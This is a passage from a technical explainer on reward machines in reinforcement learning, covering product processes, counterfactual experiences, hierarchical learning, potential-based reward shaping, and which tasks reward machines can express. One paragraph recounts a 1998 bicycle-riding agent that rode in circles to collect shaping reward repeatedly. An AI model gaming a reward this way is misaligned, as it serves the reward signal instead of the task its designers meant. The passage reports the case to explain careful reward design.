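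The size of the penalty affects how careful the agent is. In the coffee reward machine above, breaking a decoration gives 0, so the agent loses only the reward it could still have earned. If it has little chance of delivering the coffee, it has little reason to be careful. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, uses a penalty of −∞ for the same office. Any policy that might break a decoration then has an expected return of −∞, which rules it out if a safe policy exists. If no policy is safe, they all have the same expected return, and the reward no longer favours the less dangerous ones.

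### The product process

The product process is the decision process whose states are pairs of an environment state s and a machine state u. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with this probability:

- p(s′ given s, a), if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))
- 0, for any other u′

To see why the reward is Markovian here, suppose the agent is in (s, u) and takes action a. Because the environment is a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state s′ depends only on s and a. The label depends only on s, a and s′, and together with u it determines both the reward and the next machine state. Anything that happened before the agent reached (s, u) therefore enters the calculation only through u.

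In the product process for the grid, the step up from (7, 6) to (7, 7) has a separate transition for each machine state. It gives a reward of 1 from ((7, 6), "Red, green") and 0 from ((7, 6), "None"). The policy can also go left at (3, 2) when the machine is in "None" and right when it is in "Red". The 11-move tour is therefore possible without any other memory.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product process as in the original environment with the machine attached. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn the task, and any guarantee that it finds an optimal policy for a Markov decision process still applies. The product process is larger, however, so the table of Q-values for the grid grows from 256 entries to 7 × 256 = 1,792, since the "Done" state needs none.

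At each step, the agent needs both the environment state and the machine state. Either the environment's software runs the machine and passes its state to the agent, or the agent has the machine and the labelling function and tracks the state itself. In Li and colleagues' GeoGrid agent, the policy network turns the image into 2,048 numbers and adds one input for each machine state.

The agent still needs the machine state after training, even though nobody is computing rewards. Without it, the agent cannot tell whether to go left or right at (3, 2). It must therefore keep receiving labels for as long as it operates, which is harder when the labels have to come from images.

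### Fixed-order sketches

A list is a simpler way to describe a task with several steps. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) gave agents short sequences of named subtasks, called sketches. In a game based on Minecraft, for example, the sketches for making planks and sticks both begin with "get wood".

The agent receives no definition of "get wood" and is rewarded only for completing the whole task. It has a separate small policy for each name and reuses it wherever that name appears. Each policy controls the agent until it selects a special "stop" action, and then the next policy on the list takes over. Since the same policy has to work in several tasks, training tends to turn it into a reusable skill.

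A sketch is easy to write because it needs no labelling function. But it advances to the next item in the list when the current policy stops, even if the agent has not obtained any wood. A reward machine changes state only when the labelling function detects the event. A sketch also does not define the reward, so someone must program that separately.

Sketches also fix the order. The sketch for a bridge might be "get iron, get wood, use factory", although the agent could also get the wood first. Toro Icarte and colleagues converted ten of these tasks into reward machines and removed the unnecessary ordering from six of them. The bridge machine then has five states instead of four, one each for having nothing, only iron, only wood, or both, and one for being done. For a bed, the agent must get wood and take it to a toolshed, get grass at any point, and finish at a workbench. The bed machine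 has seven states instead of five.

The extra states can save the agent many moves, because no single order is best from every cell. If the agent starts at (6, 7) in the three-object grid, it can visit blue, green and red in 11 moves. With a machine that requires red, green, blue, it needs 19. From the usual start at (3, 2), that fixed order adds no moves.

The 19-move route is optimal for the machine the algorithm was given, so an algorithm that learns it has not failed. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* that an optimal policy for the task requires a machine that encodes all the ways of doing it.

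### Keeping the machine manageable

Since the any-order task needs 2ⁿ states, the remaining options are to describe them more compactly or to change the task.

Ten yes-or-no variables such as "once red", one for each object, are enough to identify any of the 1,024 states. A short logical formula can also describe the task, but Alechina and Logan note that in the worst case the number of states in the resulting machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Neither description reduces the number of situations the agent may face, which in the 64-cell grid with ten objects is up to 65,536 pairs of cell and machine state.

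Hierarchies make the description smaller when a task has repeated parts. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allow one reward machine to call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, control returns to the caller, and a stack records where to resume. A machine cannot call itself, directly or through other machines.

In the paper's version of Minecraft, making a book requires paper and leather, obtained in either order, followed by one more event. Making paper takes two events in sequence, as does making leather, and each has its own reward machine. The book machine calls both. Other tasks can reuse them; for example, a map requires paper and a compass, so its machine can also call the paper machine.

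Every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proved that the single machine's size can grow exponentially with the number of levels. For example, suppose a three-state machine represents "red then green", a second machine calls it twice, a third calls the second twice, and so on up to ten levels. The hierarchy has 30 states, not counting a trivial one that ends each chain of calls. The top machine accepts after 1,024 events, so an equivalent single machine would need 1,025 states.

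Hierarchies are much less useful for visiting ten different objects in any order. The task that remains after visiting red differs from the one that remains after visiting green, so there is little to reuse. Suppose instead that the objects are in two rooms, five in each, and the agent must finish one room before it starts on the other. A single machine for this task needs 124 states, down from 1,024 without the restriction on order. A hierarchy reduces the total further to 68, with a four-state top machine that calls a 32-state machine for each room.

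The restriction comes from how calls work. Once the machine for one room has started, visits to objects in the other room have no effect until that machine finishes. The agent therefore gets no credit for a detour to a nearby object that it can see through the doorway.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested whether hierarchies help agents learn. They wrote hierarchies by hand for three tasks in a four-room grid with lava, and compared them with the smallest equivalent single machines. Agents using the hierarchy learned faster on the two harder tasks and at a similar speed on the simplest one. The benefit was smaller when the agent could not reach a dead end or when rewards were frequent.

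Varricchione and colleagues start from a planning model, which lists high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. In their example, the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A partial-order plan lets the agent get wood and iron in either order, because it fixes only the orderings that matter rather than the whole sequence of steps. Their algorithm finds all the partial-order plans and combines them into one reward machine, so the agent can also choose which bridge to build.

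They proved that this machine's best policy is at least as good as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan. But the machine can still exclude the best route if the planning model omits an option, such as grass.

In experiments on three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, agents with the combined machine got higher rewards than agents with single-plan machines but took longer to learn. On one map, the task was to get either gold or a gem. The agent with the combined machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps, the same as an agent whose only plan was to get the gem. An agent that had to build a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps. One that had to build an iron bridge could not complete the task after 10 million training steps.

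This method avoids imposing an unnecessary order, but it can make the number of states grow even faster. Each machine state is a possible beginning of a plan, so red-then-green and green-then-red are separate states. For three objects in any order, the method gives 11 states instead of eight, and for ten it gives about 6.2 million instead of 1,024, unless the designer merges states with the same work left to do. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a diverse sample of the plans instead of all of them, which would make the machine smaller but the policy somewhat worse.

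## How does an agent learn from a reward machine?

Any standard algorithm can learn a task in the product process, but it has to learn about each machine state separately. If the agent also has the reward machine, it can use the machine's structure to learn from fewer steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues described three ways to do this: counterfactual experiences, hierarchical learning and automated reward shaping. They compared all three with ordinary learning in the 2022 journal version of *Reward Machines*.

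### Q-learning on the product process

The baseline is Q-learning with one estimate for each combination of environment state s, machine state u and action a. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it takes a random one, so that it keeps exploring. After each step it makes this update:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a))

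The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves toward the target, r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′). If the step ends the episode, the target is just r.

Suppose every estimate in the three-object grid starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent has visited red and green, and now steps up from (7, 6) onto blue. The target is 1, so the estimate for that step rises to 0.5. In a later episode, the agent steps up from (7, 5) to (7, 6) with the machine in the same state. The target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for this step rises to 0.225. Values spread backward from the reward in this way, but until the agent first completes the tour by chance, every target is 0 and no estimate changes.

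*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) lists the conditions under which Q-learning with a table converges to an optimal policy. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move as far as necessary, and the squares of the rates must have a finite sum, so that random errors average out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meets both requirements. These conditions are also sufficient in the product process.

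Convergence in the limit can still be very slow. In the grid, the baseline has to learn the way to blue four times, once for each machine state in which blue is still unvisited.

### Counterfactual experiences

A move in the grid leads to the same cell whatever the machine state is. An agent that has the machine can therefore compute the reward and next machine state that the same move would have produced from every other machine state. Each result is a counterfactual experience, and the agent uses it in the same update as a real one.

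On the nine-move route, the machine is in "None" when the agent steps up onto blue. That step gives seven training examples, one real and six counterfactual.

| Machine state before the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real one) | Blue | 0 |
| Red | Red, blue | 0 |
| Green | Green, blue | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 0 |
| Red, green | Done | 1 |
| Red, blue | Red, blue | 0 |
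| Green, blue | Green, blue | 0 |

If all estimates start at 0, the real example changes none of them. With the example for "Red, green", the estimate for stepping up from (7, 6) rises to 0.5. The agent has learned something about how to finish a tour, although it has never reached red or green.

These extra examples do not invalidate Q-learning's convergence guarantee. The target in Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, so the algorithm can learn from steps the agent took for another purpose. The next states only have to occur with the right probabilities, and they do, because the probability of reaching s′ depends on s and a but not on the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues concluded that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual experiences also converges to an optimal policy. Algorithms that can learn only from their current policy's own behaviour,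 such as PPO, cannot use the examples this way.

Toro Icarte and colleagues had already used the same idea in 2018, in an algorithm called Q-learning for Reward Machines, or QRM. It keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. It can also use each step to learn about several tasks. In an example with three office tasks, each step updates 13 sets of estimates, so an agent that passes the office while on patrol also learns how to get there for a delivery.

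QRM and the later method, counterfactual experiences, perform identical updates when values are stored in a table. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while counterfactual experiences train a single network that takes the machine state as an input. The single network is much easier to program. The two methods did about equally well in a test with moving balls, but the single network had three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64. Neither method is guaranteed to converge with neural networks.

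Counterfactual experiences can be wrong if objects disappear when the agent collects them, as Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*. Suppose the environment state contains only the agent's position, and the agent walks over a cell from which it has already taken a box. Nothing happens, so the counterfactual experience for "box not yet collected" would teach the agent that the cell never had a box. Adding the remaining boxes to the state would make the experience correct but useless, because a box cannot be both gone and uncollected. In their experiments, Levina and colleagues generated counterfactual experiences only for machine states the agent could still reach.

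### One sub-policy for each transition

Hierarchical learning divides the task into smaller ones, and the agent learns one sub-policy for each transition between two machine states. In the three-object grid there are 12, such as one for getting from "None" to "Red" and another for getting from "Blue" to "Red, blue". A high-level policy chooses a sub-policy, which then controls the agent until the machine changes state or the episode ends. This method uses a single reward machine, whereas Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed hierarchies of machines.

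The sub-policy for getting from u to v learns from the machine's own reward plus an extra term:

- r⁺ if the step moves the machine to v
- r⁻ if the step moves the machine to some other state
- 0 if the machine stays in u

In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. Every real step trains all the sub-policies at once, in the same way as counterfactual experiences. The high-level policy learns only when a sub-policy ends. If that takes k steps and R is the discounted reward from the machine during those steps, the update is:

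Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + α × (R + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, v′) − Q(s, u, v))

This method often learns quickly because each sub-policy gets a reward as soon as it reaches its own goal, long before the agent completes the whole task. But that reward doesn't depend on what comes next. Suppose an agent must bring coffee to an office and can get it from either of two stations. One is three steps from the agent and ten from the office, while the other is five steps from the agent and four from the office. The whole delivery takes 13 steps through the nearer station and nine through the farther one, so with γ = 0.9 the returns are about 0.28 and 0.43. But the sub-policy for getting coffee is rewarded on reaching a station, after three steps or five, for returns of about 0.81 and 0.66, so it learns to go to the nearer one.

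The high-level policy cannot correct this, because getting coffee at either station causes the same machine transition, so both stations share a sub-policy. Q-learning on the product process avoids the mistake. When the agent gets coffee, the Q-learning target includes the value of having coffee at that station, which is higher if the station is closer to the office.

The three-object grid does not have this problem because it has only one object of each colour. Each sub-policy therefore has a single goal cell, and the fastest route to that cell is also the best.

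*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the sub-policies are fixed and the goal is the highest average reward per step, the expected squared error of the high-level estimates after k rounds of updates is roughly proportional to 1/k. But the estimates converge to the values of the best choice among the available sub-policies, so more training at this level does not help if none of them goes to the right coffee station.

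Committing to a sub-policy can also waste time. If the agent is chasing a red ball and a green one drifts close by, the high-level policy cannot redirect it until the machine changes state. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish the loss caused by this commitment from the loss caused by what the policies learn. In their experiments, changing when the agent could switch and changing the learning target brought complementary gains.

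### Shaping rewards with the machine

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide the agent before it completes the task. Carelessly chosen rewards can change which behaviour is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly.

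In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where Φ is a potential function that assigns a number to each state. The result also covers potentials that depend on the machine state, since the machine state is part of the state of the product process.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat it as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label at each step, and repeat this calculation until the values stop changing:

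v(u) = max over labels σ of (δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)))

Terminal states have a value of 0. In the machine for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration, "Has coffee" has a value of 1, because one more label can end the task with a reward of 1. "No coffee" is one label further away, so its value is 0.9. The potential is the negative of the value, so it is −0.9 for "No coffee", −1 for "Has coffee" and 0 for both terminal states.

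| Step | Extra reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee, machine state unchanged | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| Get coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Has coffee, machine state unchanged | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Deliver the coffee | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Getting the coffee earns nothing immediately, but each waiting step afterwards earns 0.1 instead of 0.09. Breaking a decoration earns a large extra reward because it raises the potential from a negative value to 0. The designer cannot remove this extra reward by giving failure a lower potential than success, because the proof requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

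The extra rewards don't change the optimal policy because they add up to the same total for every policy. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Only the first and last potentials remain, so over T steps the total is γᵀΦ(last) − Φ(first). For any episode that starts in "No coffee" and reaches a terminal state, the total is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9.

Shaping adds 0.9 to the agent's discounted return in each of three cases. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets the 0.9 at once. One that wanders forever gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + …, which sums to 0.9. In the six-step delivery from the previous section, the agent gets about 0.24 before it reaches the coffee, 0.07 after that and 0.59 for the last step. The delivery also earns the machine's own reward, worth 0.59 after discounting, so its return is 1.49, compared with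 0.9 for the other two. That difference of 0.59 is the same as without shaping.

If an episode stops after 20 steps while the agent still has no coffee, and the last potential is −0.9, the extra rewards add up to only 0.79. An agent that cannot finish in time would then do better by breaking a decoration. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes have a finite length, the potential must be 0 wherever they end. With that change, wandering until the time limit is worth 0.9 again.

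This way of computing potentials works only for simple reward machines, because it does not use the environment's states or actions. It also treats every event as one step away, so the potentials are the same whether the coffee is in the next cell or at the other end of the building.

### The 2022 experiments

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent always learned several tasks at once, so some readers thought QRM worked only in that setting. The 2022 experiments therefore also included single tasks. Most scores were average reward per step, because discounted return exaggerates small differences. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second gets 96% of the best policy's average reward but only 66% of its discounted return with γ = 0.9.

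In the office grid, the agent alternated between four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations. Each task also required it to avoid breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, agents with counterfactual experiences quickly learned to do all four optimally, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning. Hierarchical learning was faster at first but settled on worse policies. In 60 more runs with only the coffee-and-mail task, the methods ranked the same, but counterfactual experiences had a smaller lead over ordinary Q-learning.

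The crafting grid used ten Minecraft-like tasks adapted from Andreas and colleagues, on ten random maps with six runs each. Rewards were rarer than in the office, and the differences between methods were much larger. Ordinary Q-learning made almost no progress, while the other two methods ranked in the same order as before.

In both grids, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual experiences, but it did not help hierarchical learning and made it worse in the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues could not explain why it got worse. The starting estimates may explain some of the benefit. They were all set to 2, deliberately too high, so that the agent would try every action. Shaping subtracts the potential from each true Q-value, so in the coffee task, starting at 2 with shaping is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in "No coffee" and 1 in "Has coffee" without it. The true unshaped values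 cannot exceed 0.9 and 1, respectively, so the agent has much less overestimation to correct.

The water world is the box of moving balls from the previous section. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agent used a neural network. The experiment covered ten tasks and ten random maps, with two runs per map. Counterfactual experiences gave the best final policies, whether the agent learned all ten tasks or only one. When it learned all ten, hierarchical learning was again faster early on, and shaping made every method worse.

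The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and each method had 20 runs per task. The first task was the back-and-forth run from the previous section, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The trained robot completed about nine laps with counterfactual experiences and about six with hierarchical learning. It learned to slow down before each turning point with counterfactual experiences, but with hierarchical learning it reached the point at full speed, as its sub-policy required, and ran on for several steps before it could turn. The baseline was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

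Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour hierarchical learning. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, with a reward of 1,000 only at the end. With hierarchical learning, it got there in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, some runs reached the end in 120 steps, but others did not learn the task reliably. Counterfactual experiences replay each step from other machine states, which helps an agent find a reward only if the step would have earned one in one of those states. Here only reaching the fifth marker could earn the 1,000, so no counterfactual example contained that reward until the robot got that far. The sub-policies in hierarchical learning, by contrast, earned a bonus at every marker.

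The two methods that use the machine's structure also need more computation per step. When Q-values are stored in a table, the baseline makes one update per step, the method using counterfactual experiences makes one per machine state, and hierarchical learning makes one per transition. The table below gives average running times without shaping, which had little effect on them.

| Experiment | Baseline | Counterfactual | Hierarchical |
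|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
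| Robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Robot, five markers | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The extra computation is greatest with many tasks, because each step then generates examples for every machine state of every task. Parallel hardware can reduce the time this takes. If real steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot, the extra computation may be worthwhile.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

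Later experiments mostly support the finding that counterfactual experiences help when the machine is small. Krug and Neider found that QRM reached the optimum on both tasks they tested in an office grid of 15 × 11 cells. In a continuous version of the office, QRM with neural networks did well but fell short of the optimum. They also gave an ordinary network the last 100 states, which should have been enough to cover each task, but it did worse than QRM. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines for tasks with timing constraints. Its counterfactual examples, which replay a step with different clock readings and delays, significantly raised returns in two test environments.

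Counterfactual experiences and hierarchical learning work less well with large machines. Levina and colleagues tested both on tasks whose parts can be done in any order, where each added part doubles the number of machine states. When the agent had to deliver coffee to up to six offices, counterfactual experiences still did better than ordinary Q-learning, and hierarchical learning again converged to worse policies. When it had to collect boxes, hierarchical learning was the fastest method with two boxes but failed to converge with eight. The running times of both methods grew exponentially with the number of parts, and standard reward machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.

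The QCoRM algorithm learns one sub-policy for each object, regardless of which other objects the agent has already visited. For ten objects it learns ten sub-policies, whereas hierarchical learning needs 5,120, one for each transition in the reward machine. A high-level policy chooses the order in which to visit the objects, using estimates of how many steps remain. QCoRM still needs one such estimate for each machine state, but storing and updating a number takes much less memory and computation than storing and updating a sub-policy.

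QCoRM adjusts the reward for completing each part according to the length of the whole episode, so that the sub-policies don't rush. Without this adjustment, the agent learned worse policies in the water world. Levina and colleagues proved that QCoRM keeps the optimality guarantee when it uses a table. QCoRM was the best method in most of their tests, and the only one with which the HalfCheetah robot learned to visit four positions in any order.

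*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar problem with counterfactual examples in machines with counters. The number of possible counter values grew exponentially with the length of the episode, and updating all of them slowed training. On the hardest of its delivery tasks, only hierarchical agents learned to succeed consistently. Hierarchical learning can therefore still be the better choice when other methods fail to learn the task.

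The evidence on shaping is mixed. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, reports tests in which automated shaping made learning slightly less stable and the agent converged to a suboptimal policy. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only which policies are optimal, because an algorithm with limited time may not find one of them.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) made the largest improvement over QRM with QR-Max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment. QR-Max counts how often each action leads from one environment state to another, and uses those counts once the agent has tried the action 39 times in that state. Until then, it assumes the action leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent has a reason to try it. It computes a policy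 from the model by value iteration.

The counts do not depend on the machine state, so the agent needs to collect them only once. In the three-object grid, that would take 256 × 39 = 9,984 tries. R-Max, an older algorithm that does the same on the product process without sharing counts, would need seven times as many. The table gives the number of steps each algorithm took to match an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs.

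| Test | QR-Max, given the machine | QR-Max, seeing only its current state | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The maze has two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the nearer one gives a reward of 1, and delivering it from the other gives 1,000. QRM kept using the nearer one for millions of steps. This doesn't contradict its convergence guarantee, which applies only in the limit of endless exploration. Trapasso and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for QR-Max. With high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is clearly worse than optimal grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. QR-Max needs a finite list of states, or a way to sort continuous ones into groups. Agents that learn from images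 generally use deep neural networks, and Trapasso and colleagues leave combining QR-Max with these to future work.

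## Which tasks can a reward machine express, and which can it not?

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, while the number of possible histories grows without limit, so many histories must lead to the same state. Once two histories reach the same state, the machine can no longer distinguish between them.

The tasks within this limit correspond to regular languages, the sets of event sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. *Language Generation* (2025) gives an equivalent definition based on expressions, which a designer builds from single events by allowing either of two patterns, placing one pattern after another, or repeating a pattern any number of times. For example, "any number of a's, then any number of b's" is regular, but "any number of a's, then the same number of b's" is not.

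For each reward that a simple reward machine gives, the label sequences that end with that reward form a regular language. Conversely, if a task has finitely many different rewards, and a regular language describes when the agent should get each one, some reward machine can give those rewards.

### Counting parcels

Suppose a robot collects and delivers identical parcels. It should get a reward of 1 on the delivery that makes the number of deliveries equal the number of collections. The only labels are "collected" and "delivered", and nothing else in the environment state shows how many parcels are on board.

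If the robot can carry at most ten parcels, a machine with 11 states is enough, one for each number of parcels from 0 to 10. Collecting a parcel moves the machine up one state, and delivering one moves it down one. The machine gives the reward when a delivery takes it from 1 to 0.

If there is no limit on the number of parcels, no reward machine can express the task. Suppose a machine has 50 states. Before its first delivery, the robot might collect any number of parcels from 1 to 51. There are 51 possible histories but only 50 states, so at least two histories, say those with 20 and 30 parcels, lead to the same state. The robot then makes 20 deliveries. The labels are the same in both cases, so the machine gives the same reward for the 20th delivery. But the correct reward is 1 if the robot collected 20 parcels and 0 if it collected 30. The same argument works for any number of states.

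A reward machine can do some kinds of counting indefinitely. For example, it needs only three states to reward every third delivery, because it just has to track the remainder when the number of deliveries is divided by three.

A time limit on episodes also limits the count. If every collection and every delivery takes at least one step, the robot can collect and deliver at most 500 parcels in 1,000 steps, so a machine with 501 states covers every case. So in practice the designer's problem is usually the size of the machine. A proposition such as "the robot has just delivered its last parcel" would remove that problem too, because the labelling function would do the counting.

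### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

A reward machine with only a few states can express tasks that no Markovian reward can. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward function that captures them. To capture a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

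A version of one of their examples has two rooms and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action takes the agent to the other room. The task is to use a different action in each room. The agent starts in the left room, and its policy depends only on which room it is in.

With a Markovian reward, the return is the sum of one part from the action in the left room and another from the action in the right room. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted rewards from always using action 1 or 2 in the left room, and y₁ and y₂ the same for the right room.

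| Action in left room | Action in right room | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| 1 | 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| 2 | 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

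A reward machine with three states can express this task. It starts in one state and uses the other two to store the agent's last action. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the previous one. With a discount factor of 0.9, both acceptable policies have a return of 9 and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward machine can express this task too, by storing the last move. It cannot express a third example, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so any reward based on the history gives them the same return.

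These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markovian rewards could capture only some of the sets, and the fraction captured fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable Markovian reward for a finite environment or determines that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in one action, and writes each comparison as a linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy. A designer could use it to check whether a task needs a reward machine, but only for a known environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

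### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

Reward machines are one of several alternatives to Markovian rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or general ways to state an objective. An objective here ranks all the policies in an environment, possibly with ties. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The paper determines whether X can express Y for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

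A Markovian reward is a reward machine with one state, so reward machines can express every Markovian reward. The two-room task shows that Markovian rewards cannot express everything reward machines can. But reward machines cannot express everything the other alternatives can. Each of the five formalisms below can produce a ranking that the other four cannot.

| Formalism | Score of a policy |
|---|---|
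| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward from the machine |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula is true of the whole run |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step over an infinite run |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward, adjusted for how the policy spreads its probability over actions |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected discounted reward, such as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise |

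Linear temporal logic can express the objective "never fall into the pit". Suppose an agent stands on a ledge, and at each time step it either falls into an inescapable pit, with probability α, or stays where it is. If α is 0, it never falls, so the formula is true with probability 1. If α is above 0, however small, the agent is certain to fall at some point in an infinite run, so the formula is true with probability 0. Ranking the values of α by this probability therefore puts 0 first and all other values equal last.

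No reward machine can produce this ranking, because a tiny change in the policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for each step that starts on the ledge gives these returns.

| Chance of stepping off at each step | Return | Probability that "never fall" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 0 |
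| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some policies that fall are arbitrarily close to the policy that never falls, so if all the policies that fall had the same return, the policy that never falls would have that return too.

A reward machine can also express some rankings that a temporal logic formula cannot. Suppose an agent can repeat action A, B or C forever, and the designer ranks A above B and B above C. A reward machine can give the actions rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which produce returns of 10, 0 and −10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Each policy produces exactly one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so temporal logic can give the three policies only two different scores.

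In the ledge example, the reward machine and the formula give the same best policy but rank the others differently. Subramani and colleagues compared whole rankings because an agent often cannot find the best policy in practice, so the order of the imperfect ones affects what it learns. The reward machine's order may even be better for learning, since an agent that falls after 10,000 steps on average is closer to the goal than one that jumps at once, and the formula does not reflect that. A designer who only cares about the best policy may lose nothing when a formalism cannot express a certain ranking.

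The comparison has a larger gap for reward machines because it covers only how the formalisms rank policies that choose actions from the current environment state. An agent with a reward machine normally also uses the machine state. The ranked policies have no memory, although designers use reward machines mainly for tasks that require it. In the three-object grid, this restriction excludes any policy that follows the 11-move tour.

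If one formalism cannot express every task that another can when policies have no memory, the same is true when policies have memory, as Subramani and colleagues point out. Some of their positive results do not carry over. For policies without memory, a ranking based only on the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs can match the ranking of any reward machine, but this fails for policies with memory. Suppose two agents each choose their first action, 1 or 2, by tossing a coin. One then repeats that action forever, and the other alternates. At every step, both agents have a 50% chance of taking either action, so their expected counts are the same. But the machine that rewards a change of action gives the first agent a return of 0 and the second a return of 9. Subramani and colleagues did not settle how several pairs of formalisms compare for policies with memory.

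### From temporal logic to a machine

The logic used in the 1990s for non-Markovian rewards describes the past, with operators such as "once" and "previously", whereas linear temporal logic describes the future. Linear temporal logic has four main operators besides "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Next p | p is true at the next step |
| Always p | p is true now and at every later step |
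| Eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p until q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that |

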